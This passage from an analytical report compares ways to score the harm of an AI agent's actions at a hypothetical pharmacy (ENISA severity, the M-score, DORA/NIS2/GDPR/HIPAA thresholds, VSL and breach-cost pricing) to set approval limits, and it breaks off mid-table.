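*CB*, the circumstances of the breach, starts at zero. The assessor adds 0.25 if known recipients got the data, or 0.5 if the number of recipients is unknown. The assessor also adds up to 0.5 if data were altered, up to 0.5 if data were unavailable, and 0.5 if there was malicious intent.

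A total below 2 is low, 2 to just under 3 is medium, 3 to just under 4 is high, and 4 or more is very high, meaning people may suffer consequences they never overcome.

Suppose the pharmacy's export contains names, dates of birth, email addresses and medicines, and goes to one known outside address by mistake. Then

$$SE = 4 \times 1 + 0.25 = 4.25$$

which is very high. If the agent replaced all the identifying details with codes, and the recipient had no way to link the codes to people, *EI* would fall to 0.25 and the severity to 1.25, which is low.

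For the log purge, suppose the rows record the behaviour of customers who appear only as code numbers. Nobody needs the rows any more, so *CB* is zero and the severity is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The formula therefore ranks the export of 400 records far above the deletion of 50,000,000 rows, whereas a count of rows wrongly ranked the deletion higher.

The number of people affected does not change the score. ENISA asks the assessor to flag a breach that affects more than 100 individuals, but the flag does not alter the severity. Exporting one patient's prescriptions would score 4.25, the same as exporting those of all 2,000,000 customers. More data raises the score only if it is about the same person, such as a year of phone calls instead of a week. ENISA allows authorities to adjust the flags or move them into the score, but the default formula measures harm to each person, so an operator needs a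 separate limit on how many people an action can affect.

The formula also works poorly for anything other than disclosure. The order database on the pharmacy's storage volume contains names and medicines. If the agent deletes the volume and engineers restore it after six hours, the temporary loss adds 0.25, and the severity is again 4 × 1 + 0.25 = 4.25. The leak and the outage get the same score because *DPC* × *EI* stays the same whatever happens to the data. Even losing a spare copy of the database would score 4, or very high, although no customer would notice.

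The formula can also understate severity. Suppose the agent permanently deleted the only medication histories the pharmacy had, which the pharmacy stored under codes. The severity would be 4 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5, or low. But the codes, which protect patients if strangers read their histories, don't help patients whose histories have been deleted.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, adapted the method for incident responders and replaced the multiplication with addition, *DPC* + *EI* + *CB*. With ENISA's numbers, the named export would score 5.25 and the coded one 4.5. Removing the names would lower the score by 14%, compared with 71% under ENISA's formula. Both formulas start from the same judgements, but an operator using the ICO's would see little reason to remove the names.

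### The M-score

The M-score, unlike ENISA's formula, can account for the number of records. Harel, Shabtai and colleagues (2012) designed it in *M-Score* to estimate the harm an insider with legitimate access could do by misusing the data they see. An agent with permission to query a database is in a similar position. *Poster* (Shabtai and Elovici, 2014) describes this harm as damage to the organisation, whereas ENISA considers harm to the people in the data.

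Eng (2020), in *tkl-Score*, sets out the calculation. Each record $r$ first gets a score:

$$R_r = \frac{\min\left(1, \sum_i w_{ri}\right)}{D_r}$$

Here $w_{ri}$ is the weight, from 0 to 1, of the record's $i$th sensitive value, such as a diagnosis. $D_r$ is the number of people in the full table who share the record's identifying details, such as job, city and gender. If the record could belong to any of ten people, its score is a tenth of what it would be for a unique person. The M-score of a table of $n$ records is then

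$$M = n^{1/x} \times \max_r R_r$$

where the operator chooses $x$, which must be at least 1. The number of records matters most at $x = 1$ and hardly at all when $x$ is very large.

Eng works through a table of four lawyers in Edmonton. One is a man with HIV, whose record has weights of 1 for his disease, 1 for his medication, 0.1 for his age group and 0.4 for his initial diagnosis. These add up to 2.5, which the formula caps at 1. Another man in the full table has the same job and city, so $D_r$ is 2 and the record scores 0.5, the highest in the table. With $x = 1$, the M-score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. With $x = 10$ it is 0.57, and for very large $x$ it approaches 0.5.

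If the pharmacy's export names everyone and at least one record reaches the cap, the highest record score is 1. The choice of $x$ then makes an enormous difference:

| Records exported | M-score at $x = 1$ | M-score at $x = 2$ | M-score at very large $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,414 | 1 |

Eng finds it hard to justify any particular value between the two extremes. A good reason to choose $x = 1$ for an agent's actions is that the agent could otherwise avoid the limit by splitting up an action. With $x = 2$ and a limit of 10, the system would stop an agent from exporting 400 records at once but not from exporting them one at a time, since each export would score only 1.

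Even with $x = 1$, the M-score can be far too high because it gives every record the score of the most sensitive one. In another of Eng's examples, one record scores 1 and nine score 0.0001. Their M-score is 10, although the ten record scores add to only 1.0009. Vavilis, Petković and Zannone avoid this in their measure, L-Severity, by adding the record scores. A sum also stays the same when an agent splits an export into smaller ones, so it suits a running total better than the M-score does.

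A running total must not count the same information twice. Shabtai and Elovici describe a related score for text documents. Each time someone opens, prints or copies a file, the score adds only the information that person had not already seen. With this rule, an agent that reads one patient's record 50 times in a day would use hardly more of its limit than one that reads it once.

Dividing by $D_r$ can understate a disclosure. The other two lawyers in Eng's table are women in the same city, and both have flu. The formula halves their scores because a reader can't tell which record belongs to which woman. But anyone who knows that either of them is in the table learns that she has flu. Eng's own measure, the tkl-Score, also accounts for how varied the sensitive values are.

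Like the other misuse scores, the M-score covers only data that someone gets to see. The log purge scores zero because it exposes no records, and deleting every prescription the pharmacy holds would score zero for the same reason.

### Where the weights come from

*OCEAN* (2013), a study of privacy leaks in open government data, explains that the weights reflect the data owner's opinion of how important the data are in a given context. At the pharmacy, the owner would be the company, which might consider its supplier contracts more important than a customer's antidepressant prescription.

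Experts can assign weights directly or compare values in pairs, judging, for example, how much more sensitive an HIV diagnosis is than a flu diagnosis. *Eliciting domain expert misuseability conceptions* (Elovici, 2011), a field study, favoured pairwise comparison. However, comparing every pair takes 10 judgements for 5 medicines and 499,500 for 1,000.

The usual way of turning these comparisons into weights also divides each field's weight among its possible values, which can produce odd results. In Eng's example, an expert rates medication and age as equally sensitive, and all the values within each field as equally sensitive too. With five medications and two age groups, each medication gets a weight of 0.1 and each age group gets 0.25, so being under 30 counts two and a half times as much as taking HIV medication. An expert who considers HIV medication more sensitive can correct this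 by rating it higher, but a long list of medications would still dilute its weight.

### Multiplying tiers by records

An operator could number the tiers 1, 2 and 3 without consulting experts, then multiply each tier number by the number of records. The export of 400 prescriptions would score 400 × 3 = 1,200, and the log purge would score 50,000,000 × 1 = 50,000,000. The export would outrank the purge only if a prescription had more than 125,000 times the weight of a log row.

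The numbers 1, 2 and 3 only rank the tiers, so multiplying by them is no more meaningful than multiplying by other ordinal scores. ENISA warns that its scores are meant only for its own formula, not for comparing types of data in general. Scoring health data 4 and contact details 1 doesn't mean that leaking one prescription is as bad as leaking four phone numbers.

Multiplying the number of records by a tier's weight makes sense if somebody has decided how many records in one tier are as bad as one record in another. The operator could ask how many leaked email addresses would be as bad as one leaked prescription. If the answer is 500, the prescription should have 500 times the weight. The answer would still be a judgement, but others could see it and argue with it. The scale also needs a zero, because deleting expired logs does no harm however many there are, and a scale that starts at 1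 would count every deletion as harm.

An operator who can't settle on exchange rates can set a separate limit for each tier. The pharmacy might let its agent send out 1,000 low-tier records a day but no high-tier records without approval. The operator then doesn't have to decide how many low-tier records equal a prescription, but still has to choose each limit and decide what counts as a record. In its template for reporting breaches, the EDPB (2026) asks for the number of people and the number of records separately. Counting both is a useful precaution at the pharmacy too, where one patient may have 30 prescriptions.

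### Harmless fields that identify people together

Adding up the weights of fields assumes that each field contributes the same harm whatever else is in the record. This fails for fields that help to identify someone. *Exploring the tradeoff between data privacy and utility* reports how many records in a set of clinical data were potentially identifiable from different fields:

| Fields | Records potentially identifiable |
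|---|---|
| Sex | 0% |
| Primary diagnosis | 17.75% |
| Sex and primary diagnosis | 25.02% |
| Sending hospital | 27.71% |
| Sex and sending hospital | 38.10% |

Sex alone identified nobody, so a field-by-field assessment would give it a weight of zero. But adding it to the diagnosis made another 7% of the records identifiable, and adding it to the hospital made another 10% identifiable. These percentages depend on how many people share each value, so they will differ in other data, but the effect is general.

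Adding weights can also overstate the harm, because some fields reveal the same thing. The man with HIV in Eng's example has a weight of 1 for his disease and 1 for his medication. Someone who sees that he takes HIV drugs already knows the diagnosis, so the disease field adds little. The cap at 1 prevents double counting here, but it also means a record with an HIV diagnosis and a history of addiction cannot score higher than one with the HIV diagnosis alone. L-Severity handles overlap more directly by letting an expert record how much one value reveals about another.

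An agent can easily combine fields that a company stores separately. Suppose a pharmacy keeps customer numbers and delivery addresses in one table, rated low, and customer numbers and medicines in another, also rated low because it contains no names. If the agent joins the two, it produces a list of addresses and the medicines that people there take. The operator should therefore rate the file the agent is about to send, because a check that used only the source tables' ratings would allow it.

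### Wrong labels

Every method described so far relies on correct labels. A column called "delivery notes" could easily be labelled as harmless even though a customer has written "please leave the insulin with my neighbour" in it. Labels can also become too strict as the data ages, like those on the expired credit cards in ENISA's example.

The share of labels that are wrong is a poor measure of the damage they could do, because errors matter more for some data than for others. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) deals with a similar problem in comparing privacy policies with declared data labels. It weights each mismatch by the sensitivity of the data, so a mismatch about health or financial information counts for more. A company could check its own labels the same way:

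$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, e_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where $w_c$ is the sensitivity weight of column $c$, and $e_c$ is 1 if its label is wrong and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 columns, 50 of which contain health data. A classification program finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly marks 19 of the other 950 as health data. It has labelled 97.6% of the columns correctly. With a weight of 1 for health columns and 0.1 for the rest, the weighted error is

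$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 19 \times 0.1}{50 \times 1 + 950 \times 0.1} \approx 4.8\%$$

or twice the unweighted error of 2.4%.

Even the weighted figure makes the problem look small. Reviewers lost some time to the 19 false alarms, but each of the five missed columns could hold data on 2,000,000 customers, and the agent could export any of them as low-tier data. A mistake in a column's label also affects every row, so it doesn't average out over a large export as random errors in individual records might.

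The operator can reduce the danger by treating unlabelled columns as high-tier until someone has checked them. This doesn't help when a column already has the wrong label, or when an agent copies a diagnosis from a correctly labelled column into an email, which doesn't carry the label. To catch those cases, the operator has to check the content the agent sends.

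## Classification by several criteria in European and American law

Each unit so far gives at least one of the pharmacy's harmful actions a very low value. For example, a count of objects makes the deleted storage volume look trivial, and user-minutes give the prescription export a zero. Lawmakers had a similar problem when they decided which incidents companies must report, and mostly solved it by using several criteria, each with its own limit, called a materiality threshold.

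### The rule for European financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law on IT failures and attacks at banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. Since January 2025 these firms have had to report every "major" incident to their supervisor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out what makes an incident major.

A major incident has to affect critical services, such as systems that support an important function or financial services that need a licence. In addition, either someone must have gained malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses, or the incident must pass at least two of these thresholds:

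| Criterion | An incident passes if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | It affects over 10% of the clients using the service, over 100,000 clients, over 30% of the financial firms on the other side of its deals, over 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions, or any client or counterpart that is especially important |
| Reputation | The media cover it, different clients complain repeatedly, the firm probably can't meet regulatory requirements, or it is likely to lose clients with a material effect on its business |
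| Duration | It lasts over 24 hours, or systems that support critical functions are down for over 2 hours |
| Geography | It has an impact in two or more member states |
| Data | Data become unavailable, unreliable, inaccurate or exposed in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | Costs and losses exceed €100,000 |

Each row counts only once. An incident that affects 15% of clients and 25% of transactions passes one threshold and still needs another.

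The Commission treats malicious access separately because an intrusion may at first meet few of the other criteria and still lead to a serious leak. For the cost threshold, a firm adds up stolen funds, staff time, compensation, lost revenue and several other costs, without subtracting anything it recovers.

### Relative and absolute limits

The rule has both a percentage limit and a fixed limit for clients. If $N$ clients use the affected service, an incident passes the threshold when the number affected exceeds

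$$\min(0.1\,N,\ 100{,}000)$$

The 10% threshold is easier to reach for services with fewer than a million clients, while larger services reach the threshold of 100,000 clients first. A bank with 20,000,000 clients passes it once an incident affects more than 0.5% of them.

The reasons for using both a fixed number and a percentage appear in the *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards*, which the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) put out for consultation in 2023. As with severity tiers, a fixed number alone would miss incidents at small firms, and a percentage alone would miss incidents that affect many people at a large firm. If an incident had to pass both limits, firms would report far too few incidents.

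The authorities also considered separate limits for firms of different sizes, but found no measure of size that worked for insurers, banks and investment firms alike. For the same reason, they set only a fixed limit on costs. They point out that small firms will seldom reach €100,000 and so will have less paperwork. But the fixed limit is a poor measure of harm to the firm. A loss of €90,000 could close a small broker and still fall below the threshold, while a loss of €110,000 would exceed it even at a large bank that would hardly notice the money.

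Unlike GitLab's severity table, the regulation specifies a denominator. A firm divides by the number of clients who use the affected service, not by the number who have an account. The regulation sets no period, so the pharmacy could still count the customers who use its checkout in a week or in a year.

### Changes between the draft and the final rule

The draft divided the criteria into primary ones (clients and transactions, data losses, critical services) and secondary ones (reputation, duration, geography, cost). The Commission changed both the way the criteria combine and several of the limits:

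| | 2023 draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria required | Two primary, or three including at least one primary | Critical services, plus either malicious access or two other thresholds |
| Critical services | Count only if the firm has escalated the incident to senior management | Count without escalation |
| Fixed limit on clients | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Limit on financial counterparts | 10% | 30% |
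| Limit on transaction value | €15,000,000 | 10% of the daily average |
| Period for recurring incidents | 3 months | 6 months |

The new combination matters most for accidental leaks. Under the draft, an incident was major if it caused a serious data loss in a critical service and senior managers had heard about it, but the final rule also requires an accidental leak to pass a second threshold to count as major.

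Dropping the escalation test removed an odd incentive, since a firm could have kept an incident below the limit by not telling its managers.

### The pharmacy's five actions under DORA

DORA doesn't cover pharmacies, so applying it to the five actions takes some assumptions:

- Each mistake counts as an IT incident, which DORA limits to unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's systems.
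- The ordering, refund and prescription systems support critical functions, and the log store does not.
- The 400,000 customers who use the checkout in a month each order once, for €40, and all live in one member state. The pharmacy then has about 13,300 orders a day.
- Only customers who try to use the service during an outage count as affected. There are 30,000 of them in 20 minutes and 60,000 in six hours, because new customers keep arriving.
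- Money that the pharmacy pays out by mistake counts as a loss. The Commission's list of costs doesn't mention mistaken payments, and the nearest item is "expropriated funds".

| Action | Critical service | Thresholds passed | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge expired logs (action 1) | No | None | No |
| Change a payment setting (action 2) | Yes | Reputation | No |
| Export prescription records (action 3) | Yes | Data, reputation | Yes |
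| Issue wrong refunds (action 4) | Yes | Transactions, cost | Yes |
| Delete a storage volume (action 5) | Yes | Clients, duration, data | Yes |

The volume deletion affects 15% of clients and stops a critical system for six hours, when the limit is two. The refunds meet the transaction threshold because 3,000 payments are more than a fifth of a normal day's orders. They also meet the cost threshold, because DORA counts the full €120,000 no matter how many customers repay.

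The payment change falls one threshold short of being major. It affects 7.5% of clients and lasts 20 minutes, and it meets a threshold only because different customers would surely complain. But the regulation counts clients who were "unable to make use of the service", which could include people who never tried. On that reading, the outage affects all 400,000 clients and the payment change is major. It would also be major if the pharmacy had customers in two member states, because the geography threshold sets no minimum number of people in the other country.

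Sending prescriptions to a stranger probably breaks privacy law, and that one breach takes the export past two thresholds because failing to meet regulatory requirements counts under both data and reputation. A supervisor who counted the breach only once would class the export as minor until a newspaper covered it or the costs exceeded €100,000. If an intruder had tricked the agent into sending the same 400 records, the export could be major immediately.

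### Incidents that repeat

Under DORA, a firm also treats small incidents as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. All but the smallest firms have to check for this every month. The Commission's reason is that repeated failures with one cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

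Suppose the pharmacy's payment change fails seven times in six months for the same reason. The downtime adds up to 140 minutes, which exceeds two hours, and together with the complaints this makes the failures major. The regulation doesn't specify how to add up the clients, so if the same 30,000 people lost service each time, the total could be 30,000 or 210,000.

The rule also deals with work that an agent splits into small parts. If the agent issues 3,000 wrong refunds one at a time because of one fault, the pharmacy must treat them as one incident. But a monthly check would come far too late to stop them. A running total would stop them in time, but the operator can't group the refunds by root cause because nobody has found the fault yet. Grouping them by agent and type of action is a workable substitute.

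### One sufficient criterion under NIS2

NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies when digital companies such as cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces must report an incident under it. One criterion is enough. Any of these companies must report an incident that has caused, or could cause:

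- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower
- the theft of its trade secrets
- a person's death or considerable damage to a person's health

Malicious access that could severely disrupt operations also qualifies. The cost limit shows that a limit can be relative, at least for companies with comparable turnovers. The limit is lower for companies with a turnover below €10,000,000.

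Other thresholds depend on the service:

| Service | Complete outage | Slow or partial service |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name lookup | Over 30 minutes | Average response slower than 10 seconds for over an hour |
| Cloud computing | Over 30 minutes | Over 5% of EU users or over 1,000,000, whichever is smaller, for over an hour |
| Data centre | Any length | Over an hour |
| Online marketplace | Any length, for over 5% of EU users or over 1,000,000, whichever is smaller | Any length, for the same number of users |

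Separate limits for each service reflect how much other companies depend on it. A five-minute outage at a data centre can make hundreds of websites unavailable. The authorities that drafted the DORA rule had rejected separate limits for each sector because a firm offering several financial services would have to apply several sets of rules.

When meeting a single criterion is enough to require a report, a low threshold leads directly to more reports. According to A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*, the Commission raised the thresholds for several types of company after its consultation.

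The pharmacy isn't an online marketplace, because it sells only its own goods. If it were one, NIS2 would give almost the opposite result to DORA for some actions. The pharmacy would have to report the 20-minute payment failure, because the whole service was down and the rule, unlike the American rule on telephone outages, has no minimum duration. It would also have to report the volume deletion. If nobody acted maliciously and no patient's health was in danger, it would not have to report the refunds or the export, because the refunds would cost far less than €500,000 and the export would affect far fewer than 5% of users.

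NIS2 also combines incidents that recur within six months, but it adds up only their financial losses. This avoids counting the same customers twice, though a marketplace's repeated small data leaks never add up to a reportable incident unless their combined financial loss is large enough.

### Risk to people and the 500-person line

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no minimum number of affected people for reporting a data breach. According to SealMetrics' *Incident reporting*, a company must currently notify the data protection authority within 72 hours if a breach poses a risk to people's rights and freedoms. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

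The prescription export would almost certainly meet both tests, since it reveals the health data of 400 named people to a stranger. A breach affecting one patient could meet them as well. The volume deletion could also count as a breach, because the GDPR covers lost data as well as disclosed data. The risk from six hours without the order database depends on whether anyone urgently needed their medicine.

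American health-privacy law sets reporting rules by the number of people affected. Under the breach notification rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a company must report a breach of unsecured health data that affects 500 or more people to the federal health department within 60 days of discovery. It can wait to report a smaller breach until 60 days after the end of the calendar year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the company must also inform the local media.

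If HIPAA covered the pharmacy, its export of 400 records would fall below the threshold. If the pharmacy discovered the breach in January 2026, it might not notify the department until March 2027. It would still have to notify the 400 patients within 60 days, because that duty applies however few people a breach affects. HIPAA sensibly uses the number of people affected to set how soon the government and the public find out, but not whether the patients do.

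### The EU's digital omnibus

The European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" in November 2025 to simplify several EU digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would give companies 96 hours to report a data breach and introduce a common reporting form. CMS's *The EU's digital omnibus* explains that companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches that pose a high risk, which is already the test for telling the people affected. Companies could also send reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA through a single entry point.

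The single entry point would change where companies send their reports, but not which incidents are major under DORA or significant under NIS2. For the pharmacy, the higher GDPR threshold would make little difference to the export, which poses a high risk anyway, but it could remove the duty to report the volume deletion if the six-hour gap delayed some orders without endangering anyone.

These changes were still some way from becoming law in mid-2026. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the AI part of the package on 7 May, while the GDPR part remained much more contested. The GDPR and cybersecurity provisions were still under negotiation two weeks later, when the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) presented member states with a revised compromise. Bright Defense's *EU Digital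 Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* says the EU's data protection authorities supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, and dates the parliamentary committees' draft report to 22 June. The full Parliament and the Council normally take many months to agree after a draft report, so companies in late 2026 should still apply the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold.

### Deaths and damage in frontier-AI laws

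California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, uses much higher thresholds. It requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must report some incidents that don't meet these thresholds, such as a loss of control over a model that causes even one death or injury.

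The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

These limits suit a law about whole models, but they can't help an operator choose between an agent's everyday actions, because such actions rarely come near them. None of the pharmacy's five actions does. California's definition also covers only harm from a single incident, so a million small losses with the same cause might not count, however large their total.

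### Evidence on over- and under-reporting

The European Supervisory Authorities tested three ways of combining DORA's criteria, using payment incidents that firms had already reported as major under earlier rules. All three caught every prominent incident in the sample. One, which required two criteria including a primary one, also caught 80% of the less prominent incidents, which the authorities regarded as over-reporting. Another, with narrower definitions, caught none of those but would have missed prominent incidents at investment firms. The authorities chose the third for their draft as a compromise.

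The test is weak evidence. Its sample may have been as small as 15 incidents, since every percentage in the results fits that number. The figures for the chosen version also conflict. It reportedly caught the same shares of prominent and less prominent incidents as the first version, but 87% of the whole sample instead of 93%. The European Supervisory Authorities had no data on minor incidents, so they couldn't estimate how many of them each version would wrongly catch. The Commission then adopted a different rule.

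The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in DORA's first year, or 0.18 per firm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. Nearly 40% of the reports listed costs of zero, about 10% listed costs below €1,000, and another 15% left the field blank.

The authorities suggest that firms detected and contained most incidents quickly, but over-reporting would produce similar figures. The number of clients affected is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because an incident may be major for other reasons. For example, an internal system failure that lasts three hours and disrupts branches in two countries passes two thresholds even if no client notices.

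The cost figures are harder to believe. Firms are supposed to include the time their staff spend on an incident, so a major incident should almost always cost something. The authorities suspect reporting mistakes, and some firms entered dates in the field for recovered money.

The total also overstates the number of separate events. If a shared supplier fails, each affected firm reports its own major incident, so one failure can produce dozens of reports. The February 2025 outage of TARGET2, the eurozone's system for large payments, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal that April each caused a visible peak in reports.

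There are also some signs of under-reporting. Banks reported 0.57 incidents each, about three times the average. The European Supervisory Authorities attribute this partly to banks' digital services and shared suppliers. They also point out that banks have had to report such incidents since 2018, whereas firms in other sectors may not yet recognise everything they should report. Nobody can measure how much those firms miss, because firms don't report incidents they judge to be minor.

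### Criteria an operator can use before an action

Like severity tiers, reporting rules apply to incidents that have already begun, but some of their criteria work just as well before an action. The pharmacy can look up how many customers use a service, which countries they live in and whether a file contains health data. DORA lets firms estimate the number of affected clients from comparable periods. Under NIS2, a company that can't count the affected users has to use the largest number it thinks possible, which is also a good rule for an agent's actions.

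Downtime and cost both have to be forecast, and cost is much harder to forecast. Firms have difficulty estimating cost even after an incident. According to the authorities' draft, payment companies almost never used the cost criterion in the earlier rules and generally found it too complex.

Media coverage and complaints appear only after an action. Malicious intent is also a poor criterion for a single action, because an operator usually can't see it in advance and because it concerns why an action went wrong rather than how far its effects reach.

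European law applies some of these thresholds to harm that hasn't happened. NIS2 includes incidents that are "capable of causing" a listed harm. DORA lets firms voluntarily report serious cyber threats, which they judge partly by whether, if the threat materialised, it could affect critical services or pass the client or geography threshold. An operator could assess an agent's proposed action in the same way, but a measure of blast radius should leave out DORA's further requirement that the threat be likely.

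Mistakes in classifying a past incident can also be easier to correct than mistakes in approving an action. Under DORA, a firm sends a brief first notice within 4 hours of classing an incident as major and within 24 hours of learning about it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and the firm can still decide that the incident wasn't major. An operator who wrongly approves a deletion may be unable to undo it.

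Supervisors also set their limits partly to keep paperwork down, so a good deal of harm can fall below them. On the assumptions above, if the pharmacy adopted DORA's rule as its threshold, the agent could change the payment setting without asking anyone and leave 30,000 customers without service for 20 minutes.

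## Converting harm to people and data into money

European reporting rules set separate limits for clients, hours and euros, so nobody has to decide how many leaked prescriptions are as bad as an hour without service. The alternative is to make that decision openly by giving each kind of harm a price, which would let an operator compare all of an agent's possible actions on one scale.

### The argument for a single scale

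The argument for converting these harms into money is that an operator has to choose between unlike harms anyway. If the pharmacy's staff can review 50 of the agent's actions a day, each export they check means one fewer refund or settings change they can check. They still make this choice if they refuse to compare the harms, because some actions will run without a review.

The next premise is that consistent choices imply a rate of exchange. Suppose one team at the pharmacy accepts 100 customer-hours of outage to keep one prescription from leaking, while another team lets one prescription leak to save 10 customer-hours. If both teams had done the opposite, one prescription would still have leaked, but customers would have lost 90 fewer hours. The teams can rule out this kind of waste only by valuing a leaked prescription at the same number of customer-hours.

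The last premise is that a stated rate is better than a hidden one. Separate limits also imply rates. Suppose the pharmacy requires approval for changes that could cause a loss of more than 120,960 user-minutes and for exports of more than 1,000 email addresses. If it considers the two limits equally strict, it treats one leaked address as equal to about 121 user-minutes. Hardly anyone would notice that rate in a configuration file, but people could dispute it if the operator wrote it down.

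These premises support a single scale, but it doesn't have to be money. The pharmacy could express every harm as an equivalent number of leaked prescriptions. Money is convenient because some harms and most precautions already have a price. If a review takes €10 of an employee's time, an operator who knows roughly how often the agent is wrong can work out which reviews are worth the cost.

### Objections and replies

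A threshold only has to separate the actions that may run from those that need approval, so it may not need prices. The pharmacy can stop the prescription export and allow the log purge without deciding how much worse the export is. This argument holds for actions far from the limit. Closer to it, the operator needs a rate, but a rough one is often enough. Suppose leaking one prescription is as bad as 100 to 1,000 customer-hours of outage. Exporting 400 prescriptions is then worse than the payment failure (10,000 customer-hours) at any rate in that range, but whether it is worse than the volume deletion (180,000 customer-hours) depends on the rate.

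Some pairs of harms may also have no exchange rate. An operator may be unable to say whether revealing one patient's HIV diagnosis is worse than stopping the service for a day. If the two were equally bad, adding a minute to the outage would make it worse than the disclosure. If the operator still can't decide with the extra minute, the two harms were not equal, even though neither seemed worse. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases show that the harms are incomparable or only that the comparison is vague or difficult. Either way, the operator can use a range of rates and ask a person whenever the answer depends on the rate.

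Another objection is that a company must not expose a patient's diagnosis, however much money it would save. Pricing the harm doesn't permit anyone to cause it, but a monetary threshold would, because it allows any action priced below the limit. An operator who accepts this objection should forbid exports that expose diagnoses, whatever their price. The company still can't eliminate accidental leaks without closing the pharmacy, so it has to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

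Finally, prices based on what people would pay depend on their income. A rich customer might pay €100 to keep a prescription secret and a poor one €10, even if exposure would harm the poor customer more. A company that used each customer's own price would protect the rich first. Using the average price for everyone solves this within a country, but the average will still be lower in a poor country than in a rich one. A company that operates in both would have to choose a common price on some other basis.

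### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on deaths when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The price is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists derive from what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If a person would pay $w$ to reduce the risk by $\Delta p$, then

$$\text{VSL} = \frac{w}{\Delta p}$$

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million. To see what this means, suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

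Economists infer $w$ from choices people make between money and safety, such as which jobs to take and which consumer products to buy (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*, 2016). If workers earn $1,420 a year more in a job that carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death than in a similar but safer job, the implied VSL is also $14.2 million. The inference fails if the workers don't know the risk, or if they take the dangerous job because they can't find another.

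The department uses one figure for its analyses, but raises it as prices and real incomes rise. It has grown by 56% in 13 years, from $9.1 million in 2012. The methods are also open to dispute. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance on the VSL that it had issued less than two years earlier. Its notice on GovInfo cites weak evidence, a mismatch with other federal guidance and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulations.

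The VSL applies only to small risks spread over many people, and it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. If the pharmacy's agent is about to send a named patient a fatal dose, the operator should stop it without consulting the VSL.

The VSL is better suited to the six-hour outage. Suppose the outage raises the risk of death by 1 in 10 million for each of the 60,000 customers who try to order. The expected number of deaths is 0.006, or about $85,000 at the VSL. But nobody has measured that risk. If it were 1 in a million, the result would be $852,000.

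### The value of lost electricity supply

Economists' methods for pricing outages are most developed for electricity. The value of lost load is the harm, measured in money, from each kilowatt-hour that customers want but can't get. It is usually many times the price of the electricity, and network planners compare it with the cost of spare capacity.

Economists can estimate the cost of a power outage by asking customers what they would pay to avoid one or what compensation they would accept for one, or by looking at what customers spend on backup generators. For businesses, they can also divide the value of output by the electricity used to make it. A bakery that adds €500 of value a day and uses 250 kilowatt-hours would lose €2 for each kilowatt-hour not supplied. This estimate is too high if the bakery can catch up the next day, and too low if the outage ruins bread already in the oven.

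An operator could similarly price each customer-hour without service. At €1 per customer-hour, the pharmacy's payment failure would cost customers €10,000 and the volume deletion €180,000. The deletion would cost 18 times as much as the payment failure at any hourly price, but setting a price lets the operator compare outages with refunds.

The price of lost electricity varies with the time of day, the type of customer and the length of the outage. An hour without power does little to the food in a full freezer, but a day can spoil all of it. The pharmacy could likewise put a higher price on each hour of lost service once customers start to run out of medicine.

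These prices measure harm to customers, which can be much larger than the company's own loss. The pharmacy normally takes about 3,300 orders of €40 in six hours, or €133,000 in revenue. If a third of those customers buy elsewhere and the pharmacy earns 20% on each sale, it loses about €9,000 in profit. A threshold based on lost profit would rate the deletion at one-twentieth of the harm estimated from customers' time, even with that time priced at €1 an hour.

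### What a breached record costs a company

The best-known prices for data breaches come from IBM's yearly survey of breached companies. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the global average at $4.99 million per breach. An operator pricing an agent's data export would want a cost per record, and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives $160 for a record with a customer's personal data.

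The research firm Ponemon Institute collects the data by interviewing people at breached organisations, 600 of them for the 2025 edition. It adds up four kinds of cost, which together made up that year's average of $4.44 million:

| Cost | Average per breach, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Finding and investigating the breach | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | $1.38 million |
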